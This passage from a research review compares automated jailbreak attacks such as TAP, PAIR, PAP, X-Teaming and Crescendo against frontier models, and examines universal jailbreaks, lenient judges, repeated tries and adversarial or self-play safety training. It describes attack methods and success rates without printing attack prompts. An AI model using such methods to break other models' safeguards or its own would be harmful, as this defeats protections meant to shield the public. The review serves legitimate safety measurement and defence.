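The models also failed on different subjects. With TAP and PAP pooled, 21.9% of exploit development attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%. A single overall rate for each model does not show these differences. It also depends on the mix of requests, as with HarmBench, because the 55 subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests each.

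Some of Fable 5's apparent resistance came from empty replies. It returned a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of the pooled attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that drew a reply, TAP had similar success rates across the models (10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1), while PAP's rates still differed widely (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, in the same order). Franco concludes that the models differ much more in their resistance to persuasion than to search.

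That conclusion is based on correcting for empty replies, but an empty reply protects the public as well as a refusal does. The cause of the empty replies is unclear. Franco did not model the full set of production safeguards and reached all three models through a hosted gateway, but Anthropic's classifiers may still have blocked some of the traffic. The two Fable models carry extra safeguards against cyber misuse, and their pooled rates on cybersecurity were 0.28% and 1.17%, against 9.24% for Opus 4.8. Active classifiers would produce this pattern, but so would better refusal training on cybersecurity.

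The comparison with Fable 5.1 has another weakness, because the attacker changed between rounds. Both attackers were open models from Alibaba's Qwen family with their refusals removed. Franco used a 32-billion-parameter model on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer 27-billion-parameter model on Fable 5.1. He did not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

He gives two reasons to think that Fable 5.1 really is weaker. A better attacker should help every method about equally, but from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, PAP's success rate rose eighteenfold while TAP's less than doubled. A better attacker also shouldn't make a target safer, yet TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

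The first argument is weaker than it looks, because PAP gets only one try and its success depends on how well the attacking model writes, while TAP can make up for weak writing by trying again. An attacking model that writes better could therefore help PAP much more than TAP. Only a rerun would show how much of the eighteenfold rise is due to the target model.

Fable 5 comes out as the most robust of the three models however many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but better if all five judges must agree. Under that unanimous rule, the attack success rates are 0.82% for Fable 5, 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

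All of these rates could have missed some successes, because the panel reviewed only answers that the scoring model had flagged. PAIR's measured rate of 7.66% against Opus 4.8 may also be well below what it could have achieved, because PAIR stops as soon as its scorer reports a success. The panel upheld only 15.5% of those reports, so roughly 1,800 of the 4,346 PAIR searches must have ended on a false alarm. Some of them would probably have succeeded if they had continued.

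### One attack for many requests

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks on behalf of FAR.AI, a research organisation. They built 1,500 attacks by combining 67 known techniques. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They fixed every attack in advance, including any follow-up messages, so no agent adapted to the target's answers.

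The 360 requests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each of the five domains. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. An attack counted as universal for a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of that domain's 72 requests.

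*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that none of the 1,500 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's succeeded, and against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's did. The paper puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $278 for Gemini and $58 for Grok, and estimates a minimum of $14,000 for the other two models.

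The expert's success rates closely tracked those of the random attacks across the ten combinations of domain and susceptible model, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly dropped the techniques that add nothing, and did not uncover a new kind of weakness. A newer version of a model was not always safer. Grok 4.5 blocked all ten of the biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but did as badly or worse in the other four domains.

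When none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the usual 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3 in 1,000. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of those combinations could be universal jailbreaks without contradicting the result.

The scoring makes the bar higher still. Three automatic evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, had to accept an answer. On 600 answers that people had labelled, they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. If those averages held for every attack, one with a true success rate of p would have a measured rate of

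0.764p + 0.023(1 − p),

and it would need a p of about 98% to reach 75%. The misses cannot be spread so evenly, or Grok 4.5 would hardly have yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Even so, an attack that truly worked on 80% of requests could easily have failed the test.

Fixed prompts written entirely by people produced similar results. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report that their company, Scale AI, tested six unnamed models on 1,849 single-turn prompts in September 2026. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two.

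### Any attack for each request

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported far higher rates. A single coding agent with a library of attack procedures tried to get each target model to answer 50 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, with at most ten queries per request. It succeeded on all 50 against GPT-5.6 Sol, using at most four queries for each, on 92% against Claude Sonnet 5, and on 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the answers on a five-point scale, and only the top score counted as a success. People also checked a sample of the answers, and their judgements agreed well with the model's.

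The table lists all these rates in date order. "Pair" marks an attacker that works with a separate judge or scorer. No test in the table used a larger cooperating group.

| Study | Attacker | Target | Judge | Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kritz and colleagues, 2025 | Pair: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | GPT-4o | o3, after GPT-4o | 200 requests, up to 90 conversations each | 97.5% |
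| | Pair: o3 and GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3, after GPT-4o | 200 requests, up to 90 conversations each | 60.5% |
| Hagendorff and colleagues, 2025 | Four single agents, working separately | Nine models taken together | Three models | 70 requests, any of 36 pairings | 97.1% |
| | The same four | GPT-4o / Claude Sonnet 4 | Three models | 70 requests, any of four attackers | 61.4% / 2.9% |
| Franco, June 2026, later revised | Pair: TAP (one model in both roles for Fable 5.1) | Opus 4.8 / Fable 5 / Fable 5.1 | Four of five models | 7,826 requests, one search each | 8.52% / 5.02% / 8.75% |
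| | Pair: PAIR | Opus 4.8 / Fable 5 | Four of five models | 4,346 / 3,766 searches (incomplete) | 7.66% / 4.70% |
| | Single model: PAP | Opus 4.8 / Fable 5 / Fable 5.1 | Four of five models | 7,826 requests, one rewrite each | 3.00% / 0.42% / 7.63% |
| | TAP and PAP pooled | Opus 4.8 / Fable 5 / Fable 5.1 | Four of five models | 15,652 attempts | 5.76% / 2.72% / 8.19% |
| | No agent: fixed disguises | Opus 4.8 / Fable 5 | Four of five models | 46,956 attempts | 0.17% / 0.04% |
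| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | No agent: random and expert-chosen combinations | Fable 5 / GPT-5.6 Sol | Three evaluators on GPT-5.4 mini | 1,500 attacks, universal in at least one domain | 0% / 0% |
| | No agent: random combinations | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Grok 4.5 | Three evaluators on GPT-5.4 mini | 1,000 attacks, universal in at least one domain | 1.8% / 6.3% |
| | No agent: expert-chosen combinations | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Grok 4.5 | Three evaluators on GPT-5.4 mini | 500 attacks, universal in at least one domain | 46.2% / 77.0% |
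| Oathout and colleagues, September 2026 | No agent: human-written prompts | Worst open model / closed models / best two | One model | 1,849 prompts | 44% / under 16% / under 1% |
| Ma and colleagues, October 2026 | Single coding agent | GPT-5.6 Sol / Claude Sonnet 5 / Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 requests, up to ten queries each | 100% / 92% / 80% |

### Why the findings of 2026 are compatible

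Most of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies tested different models. RedDarwin's published rates cover Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, not Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The only model that both Timm and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested is GPT-5.6 Sol. The July tests found no universal jailbreak for it, but in the October tests the attacks succeeded on every request.

The two tests counted different things. Ma and colleagues let their agent pick and alter its attack for each request, while Timm and colleagues required one unaltered attack to work almost everywhere in a domain. If ten attacks each broke a different five of 50 requests, the overall success rate would be 100%, but each attack would work on only 10% of the requests, far below the 75% that a universal jailbreak needs. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that search against a live target, which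 they acknowledge can be especially effective on the most robust models.

This cannot be the whole explanation, though. Ma and colleagues also tested some of their procedures with fixed settings, and one of them succeeded on all 50 StrongREJECT requests against GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family as Sol.

The choice of subjects probably explains much of the remaining difference. The leaderboard's requests all concern mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, where developers have concentrated their safeguards, while StrongREJECT covers a broader range of harms. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6's protection to improved safeguards around the model, with detectors for cyber abuse that monitor the model's internal activity and better coverage of universal jailbreaks. The model's own refusals were weaker, and Sol refused only 59% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. If the surrounding safeguards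 focus on the most dangerous subjects, an attacker who asks about something else mainly has to get past the model's refusals. However, no experiment has isolated this effect, and the rates in *RedDarwin* do not separate the model's refusals from the safeguards around it.

The Italian results fit with the leaderboard more easily. Franco found that a full tree search broke Fable 5 on about 5% of requests. A model can fail that often even if no single attack works on three-quarters of a domain. On cybersecurity, the one category that clearly overlaps, the pooled success rate against Fable 5 was only 0.28%.

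Fable 5's safeguards also changed between the two tests. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, the US government restricted it on 12 June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and it returned on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The returning model had a new classifier that sends requests for vulnerabilities or exploit code to Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic, as relayed by the security company F5, the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. This change came after the Italian institute published its first Fable 5 results on 15 June and before Timm and colleagues tested the model in the week of 13 July.

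People can still get past safeguards that block a fixed list of attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with the leading developers, Davies reported a 100% success rate across frontier models, although the attacks had become significantly harder. His team looks for universal jailbreaks that support a whole harmful process over many exchanges. The zero results for Fable 5 and Sol cover only 1,500 particular attacks, so a patient expert might still find one that works.

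### Newer models

None of the rates in the table covers the current flagships, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The closest figures come from developers' own tests of slightly older models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also says in the model's safety documentation that the improvement extends to longer interactions and that new rounds of automated red-teaming confirmed it. These tests cover only cyber requests, and the refusal rate measures how the model handles jailbreaks the developer already has, whereas the agent in *RedDarwin* succeeded largely by altering known attacks.

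Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The direction of that result matches Franco's finding that one persuasive message worked far better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

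Anthropic's statement that there was no critical jailbreak is also compatible with Franco's 1,282 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5.1. The statement appears in Anthropic's discussion of cyber safeguards, and only 17 of the 1,282 answers fell under cybersecurity.

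## Does cooperation help, or only more tries and lenient scoring?

A team of agents usually gets many tries at each request, and the attack counts as a success if the judge accepts any one of the answers. A high success rate can therefore come from cooperation, repeated tries, or a lenient judge. To measure what cooperation adds, researchers have to account for the other two.

### What repetition does alone

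If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula used earlier for X-Teaming's plans. A 5% chance per try becomes 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50, although the attack itself is no better.

This holds for a single request, but a measured 5% is an average over many requests of unequal difficulty. Suppose each try succeeds half the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. The average is still 5% per try, but ten tries are enough to break nearly all of the vulnerable tenth, so even fifty tries reach only about 10% of all requests.

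Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. On each request taken separately, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all the requests improved much more slowly and roughly followed a power law:

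−log(average success rate after k tries) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ,

where a and b depend on the target and the kind of attack. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a curve requires enough requests with a tiny chance of success. These hold the average down long after the easy requests have fallen. Llama 3 8B did not fit the curve, because every request eventually succeeded against it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the measured curves are clean power laws, but accepts that averaging over unequal requests can produce one.

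Attacks also gain from repetition at different speeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that was weaker on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth. They describe the spread of difficulty with a number α, which is smaller when more of the requests are very hard. The success rate after n tries then predicts the rate after a larger number N:

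success after N ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)^α.

The formula used results from 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. If an attack succeeds on 50% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.4, a value from one of the paper's simulations, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000 tries. If all the requests were equally hard, the rate would be 99.9%.

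### Repetition as a rival attack

An elaborate attack should at least beat the plain request repeated as many times. An earlier evaluation gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but the unmodified requests only one. For *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with more randomness in its answers. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier evaluation, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. The two evaluations did not use identical judges, so the five-point gap means little.

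Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on the same model with default settings and 50 AdvBench requests. When they made each request once, none of their three judges counted any answer as a success. When they made each request 100 times, the strictest judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%. An attack that succeeds on half the requests to a model like this may therefore do no better than simply repeating each request. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and current models may answer much more consistently.

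The same doubt applies to attacks spread over a conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 35% success in one turn and 86% in five, and credits the attacker's adaptation. Five independent tries at 35% would reach

1 − 0.65⁵ = 88%

if the requests were equally hard. They surely were not, so repetition alone would have done worse than that, and the conversation may well have helped. Without a run of five separate single-turn tries, nobody can say by how much.

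Chouldechova and colleagues say two success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and both are measured accurately. One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, but the 89% came from choosing among 392 answers per request, and the 31% came from one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

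The choice of requests can also undermine a comparison. In the set of 160, ten requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly do so.

Even when two attacks are allowed the same number of answers, the comparison may not show which is better. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks against Vicuna, one that keeps rewriting its prompt and one that uses a fixed template. When the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and the template only one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When both were limited to five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the template rose to 66%. But the new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, which may have hurt it as much as having fewer answers.

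### What a lenient judge adds

A judge's misses and false alarms both shift the measured success rate, as they did on the AI Security Leaderboard. Chouldechova and colleagues show that such errors can make two equally safe models appear different. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it recognises 90% of the successful attacks on one model and counts 30% of the failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. A judge's overall accuracy therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

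False alarms matter more as the number of tries grows. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common judges against human labels on two sets of answers. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On the first set it agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures. That is a good result for a single answer. But if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 failed answers would be

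1 − 0.942⁵⁰ = 95%.

If a judge's scoring errors were independent, a target that never gave in would look almost completely broken after enough tries. In practice the errors cluster, because judges rarely score a blunt refusal as a successful attack. Success rates are therefore inflated less, but the inflation still favours whichever attack collects the most answers.

Other judges made more mistakes. Mu's second set of answers was harder to judge because it left out refusals. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of these answers correctly, but more than a third of the answers it labelled as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks.

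Researchers have known about this problem for some time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4 and mostly got vacuous or incoherent answers. The model had not refused, but it had not helped either. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores an answer as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

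where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and compared nine automated judges with the human scores. The simplest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other answer as a success. It overrated answers by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 and tended to rank better jailbreaks below worse ones. PAIR's scoring instructions overrated them by 0.15. HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT were each off by about 0.01.

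Phrase matching can still reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models, including one that translates the request into another language. Translation scored highest by phrase matching, at 96.0%, but lowest when a model graded the answers with StrongREJECT's instructions, at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers from Vicuna and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

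A jailbroken model may also comply but answer badly. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the tax as the share of a model's normal usefulness lost when a jailbreak succeeds. If a model usually gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% on the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. Incompetent answers are therefore a smaller problem on strong models than they were on the models of 2024, but these figures come from multiple-choice science questions. An early trial on a longer agentic task with a version of Opus 4.6 found a loss of 40%.

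### Five attacks under the same rules

*MT-JailBench*, released in May 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to hold the budget and the judge constant. It compares five multi-turn attacks, using 159 HarmBench requests against four target models. X-Teaming has the most elaborate division of labour, while Crescendo follows one fixed strategy of gradual escalation. The other three are ActorBreaker, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door.

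The researchers ran each attack under two budgets. The abundant budget kept the attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited budget allowed 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The researchers first scored the results with each attack's own judge and then counted only the successes that three different judges all accepted.

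Each cell below gives X-Teaming's success rate first and Crescendo's second.

| Target | Abundant, own judge | Limited, own judge | Abundant, three judges | Limited, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.6% / 24.1% | 31.8% / 24.8% | 37.7% / 19.0% | 25.2% / 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% / 74.2% | 71.7% / 79.3% | 72.6% / 64.8% | 59.8% / 67.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89.9% / 72.3% | 69.2% / 73.0% | 79.3% / 64.8% | 59.1% / 63.5% |
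| Llama-3-8B | 76.6% / 61.0% | 45.3% / 57.9% | 59.5% / 52.8% | 39.0% / 45.9% |

On GPT-5, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% with a smaller budget, while Crescendo's barely changed. With the limited budget and all three judges, X-Teaming's lead on GPT-5 dropped from 32 points to 7, and Crescendo led on the other three targets by 4 to 8 points. With only 159 requests, two equally good attacks could easily differ by that much through luck, so neither has a clear advantage under strict conditions.

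X-Teaming has an advantage when the budget is large, and lenient scoring cannot explain it. Even when all three judges had to agree, it led on every target, by 7 to 19 points. Crescendo, as designed, gains almost nothing from extra exchanges, whereas X-Teaming can drop a failing conversation and start another. Restarting is valuable, but it doesn't require a team of agents. In the test of planned strategies described earlier, the two ways of writing messages performed about equally under the same retry rules.

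The extra exchanges also bring diminishing returns. When X-Teaming was allowed five times as many exchanges with GPT-5, it achieved 1.5 times as many successes that all three judges accepted.

The judge affected the scores of two other attacks, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, more than the budget did. With abundant budgets and their own judges, they scored 81.1% and 71.1% on GPT-5, both well ahead of X-Teaming. Scored by the three judges together, they fell to 20.8% and 12.0%. Limiting the budget as well lowered the rates to 11.3% and 7.6%, and by then Crescendo had risen from last of the five attacks to second.

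These corrected rates probably understate a little how well Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door work, because a lenient judge can end a search too early, as it did for PAIR in Franco's tests. With a stricter judge, both attacks might have continued and found real jailbreaks.

### Which parts do the work?

The same researchers also started with Crescendo and replaced its way of writing messages with each rival's, then its way of repairing failed messages, then its rules on when to continue, retry, restart or stop. Changing how messages were written made by far the largest difference, and every alternative to Crescendo's way of writing them lowered the success rate. Better repairs and better rules brought moderate gains.

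Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. *MT-JailBench* suggests this difference as a reason Crescendo and X-Teaming score higher. If that is right, reacting to the target is the important part, and a single model can do that. A pool of planned strategies was not always necessary either.

An attack that combined the strongest parts of two earlier attacks beat both of them on 19 of 21 target models, and it beat Crescendo by more than 20 points on several. This test held the budget constant but used only one judge. It shows that the chosen parts work well together, but not that dividing them among more agents would help. The researchers kept the best part at each stage before testing the next, so they may have missed parts that work well only in combination.

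Two other results suggest that the quality of the individual messages matters. In Franco's tests, TAP often jailbroke the Fable models before seeing a reply. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a single small attacking model succeeded on 60% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 within five turns, and on 91% after training to attack. X-Teaming scored 94.3% on the older GPT-4o, with up to 70 turns and a different judge. The comparison is loose, but one well-trained attacker can evidently achieve a success rate similar to a team's.

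### Queries and computing power

Developers of attack systems often claim that their systems are fast as well as successful, and by fast they usually mean that the system sends fewer queries to the target. Xiong, Chen and Ho (2025), in *CoP*, describe an agent that combines human-written attack principles and, in the best case, needs 17.2 times fewer queries than competing attacks. They also criticise multi-agent attacks such as X-Teaming for using too many tokens.

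*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an attacker does better when it uses the target's responses to revise its attack than when it makes independent tries with the same number of queries. But the attacker in that test was a single model, so the gain came from revision and not from dividing the work among agents.

Query counts leave out the attacker's calls to helper models, which *JailbreakSkill* (2026) counts. In its first stage of testing, PAIR made about 7 calls per request to write its attacks, while TAP made about 39 to write and prune them. TAP's judge had slightly fewer answers to score. With judge calls included, TAP made about three times as many helper calls as PAIR, so an attack that sends the target fewer queries can still need more model calls overall.

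*TRACE* (2026) proposes a simple correction, dividing the average budget per request by the success rate. As a rough example, if each request took one conversation, the averages given earlier would put X-Teaming at about 48,000 tokens per success and the note-keeping system ATTCK-R at about 75,000. ATTCK-R succeeds slightly more often but would use over 50% more tokens per success.

Nobody seems to have published the deciding comparison, between a cooperating group and a single agent with the same total computing power. *MT-JailBench* comes close, but it equalises only the number of exchanges with the target, not the computing power the attackers use for planning, scoring and rewriting. PathSeeker compared one learning agent with two, but gave them different learning algorithms. A fair test would give the group and the single agent the same underlying model and the same total number of tokens,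 and use a final judge that neither could consult during the attack. It should also test simply repeating the plain request until the tokens run out.

### Time, money and human labour

Few researchers report how long an attack takes. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an average of 3 minutes and 10 seconds for one automated attack. Most of that time went to three calls to a helper model, which took about 50 seconds each on the researchers' own hardware, so faster hardware would shorten the attack. A team of agents could also save time by pursuing several plans in parallel, but so could several copies of a single agent.

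The best price figures are Timm and colleagues' estimates for a universal jailbreak, given earlier. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. There is no comparable estimate for a cooperating group.

The prices also leave out the expert's time. On Grok, the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as random attacks were, and on Gemini 26 times as often. A team of agents that could replace such an expert might be worth its extra tokens, but no test has compared the expert's attacks with a team's while also recording the hours spent.

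Agents can do some of the preparation for an attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a planner, a coder and an auditor that together turn published attacks into working programs. Planning takes about 4 minutes, coding and testing about 20, and each audit about 3. The average attack uses 3.86 million tokens, but most of them cost less because they repeat text the model has already processed. The agents are probably much faster than a human programmer, but they are implementing attacks that had already been invented.

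Automated attackers also depend on instructions written by people. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 attacks with PAIR, keeping the attacking model and its settings the same and changing only the instructions. The instructions' length, how precisely they named the harm, and whether they included examples or definitions all predicted the success rate. When a new team of agents also uses new instructions, some of its improvement may therefore come from how a person wrote them.

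## Does training on machine-made attacks protect a model?

Training a model on automated attacks makes it harder to jailbreak, but the protection is most reliable against attacks like the ones it trained on. The method is called adversarial training, and it works as a loop:

1. An attack system collects prompts or conversations that jailbreak the model.
2. The developer turns them into lessons. One way is to replace each harmful answer with a refusal and train the model to reproduce it. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a judge rewards the safe ones.
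3. The developer retrains the model on these lessons, mixed with harmless requests so that it does not simply learn to refuse everything.
4. The attack system tries again, and whatever gets through becomes material for the next round.

Some projects stop after the third step and publish the collected attacks as a fixed dataset. Others keep the loop running and train the attacker too, so that it has to look for new weaknesses as the old ones are fixed. Researchers often call this self-play, although strictly the term means one model plays both sides.

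### XGuard-Train, a fixed dataset

Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming, their four-role attack system, to make the dataset XGuard-Train. They took 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a large public collection of prompts for safety training, and used X-Teaming to generate 30,000 conversations from them, each about five turns long. Where an attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals. XGuard-Train is about 20 times the size of SafeMTData, the ActorAttack project's training set.

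To compare SafeMTData with XGuard-Train, they retrained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, making three versions of each. The first was trained only on general instruction-following data, the second also on SafeMTData, and the third on the general data plus 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations. They then attacked every version with X-Teaming and ActorAttack. Where the paper's text and results table give different rates, this report's table lists the one from the text first.

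| Training data | X-Teaming on Qwen | ActorAttack on Qwen | X-Teaming on Llama | ActorAttack on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 79.2% | 21.4% | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| With SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 49.1% / 93.7% | 8.9% |
| With XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 22.6% / 52.2% | 18.9% |

Training Qwen on XGuard-Train roughly halved X-Teaming's success rate. If the test used the same 159 HarmBench requests as the main X-Teaming experiments, X-Teaming succeeded on 65 of them after the training, down from 126. But X-Teaming had also generated the training data. On the same assumption, ActorAttack's successes fell only from 34 to 29, which could easily be chance.

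The two figures for Llama, 22.6% in the text and 52.2% in the results table, are harder to interpret. An asterisk in the table marks 52.2% as the result of X-Teaming's larger budget, but the 80.5% for the untreated model has no asterisk. Both Llama figures correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 159 (36 and 83), so neither looks like a typing error. Most likely, the text gives the results for the ordinary budget and the table gives those for the larger one, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

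If so, the training cut X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 80.5% to 22.6% at equal effort, but an attack with more effort raised it to 52.2%. In that case, the training mainly increased the effort a jailbreak takes. The 40.9% rate on Qwen also has no asterisk, so more effort would probably have raised it too.

The SafeMTData rows show overfitting to one attack. On Qwen, training on this dataset cut ActorAttack's success by more than half but left X-Teaming's almost unchanged. A developer who tested only with ActorAttack would have concluded that the model was fairly safe. The Llama result is less clear, because the 49.1% in the text would mean that SafeMTData also gave some protection against X-Teaming. XGuard-Train has a milder form of the same weakness, since each dataset gave the best protection against the attack that produced it.

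Training on conversations also gave little protection against single-message attacks. On the jailbreak prompts in WildGuardTest, a fixed public test set, the harmful-answer rate fell from 25.8% to 23.7% for Llama and rose from 27.3% to 28.8% for Qwen.

### Letting the attacker learn as well

A fixed dataset goes out of date as soon as attackers change their methods. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) therefore alternate between training an attacking model and training its target, the defender. They first teach the attacker 20 known ways of rewriting a request, because an ordinary model mostly refuses to write attacks. Then they freeze the attacker while training the defender against it, freeze the defender while training the attacker, and repeat.

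Half of the 30,000 starting requests are harmless. The defender's reward is

R_D = R_harm + R_ref,

and the attacker's is −R_D plus a small term for keeping to the required format. R_harm is positive for a safe answer and negative for a harmful one. R_ref is positive when the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative when it does the opposite. If both terms are worth one point, refusing a harmful request earns 2 and complying with it costs 2. Answering a harmless request safely earns 2, whereas refusing it earns nothing. A defender that refuses everything therefore gives up half of the available reward.

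*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a game-theoretic reason to expect self-play training to produce a safe model. An unsafe answer scores −1, and any safe answer, including a refusal, scores 0 or more. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer at that point, the attacker could send it every time and hold the score at −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two could not have been at equilibrium.

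The proof is sound, but nobody has shown that training reaches the end point it describes. "Safe" also means only that the judge scores the answer as safe. Wen and colleagues add that the guarantee holds on average, not for every answer the defender might give. They adopt a stricter kind of equilibrium that closes this gap in theory, but concede that computing it exactly is generally infeasible for language models.

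Researchers disagree about whether one model should be both attacker and defender. In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, a single model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender, and neither role sees the other's private reasoning. Using one model avoids keeping a second in memory. Wen and colleagues object that the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender.

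Paulus and colleagues also reject the idea that the attacker should win whenever the defender loses. Under that rule, an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins only if it gets the defender to help with a harmful request or decline a harmless one.

All these designs depend on the attacker continuing to produce varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. When they trained both models through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But training the defender too does not guarantee variety. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft team also trained both models, and the attacker still converged on a narrow set of approaches despite two techniques meant to prevent this.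 The researchers suspect this is why their defender remained weak against DAN, a set of human-written jailbreaks unlike anything the attacker produced.

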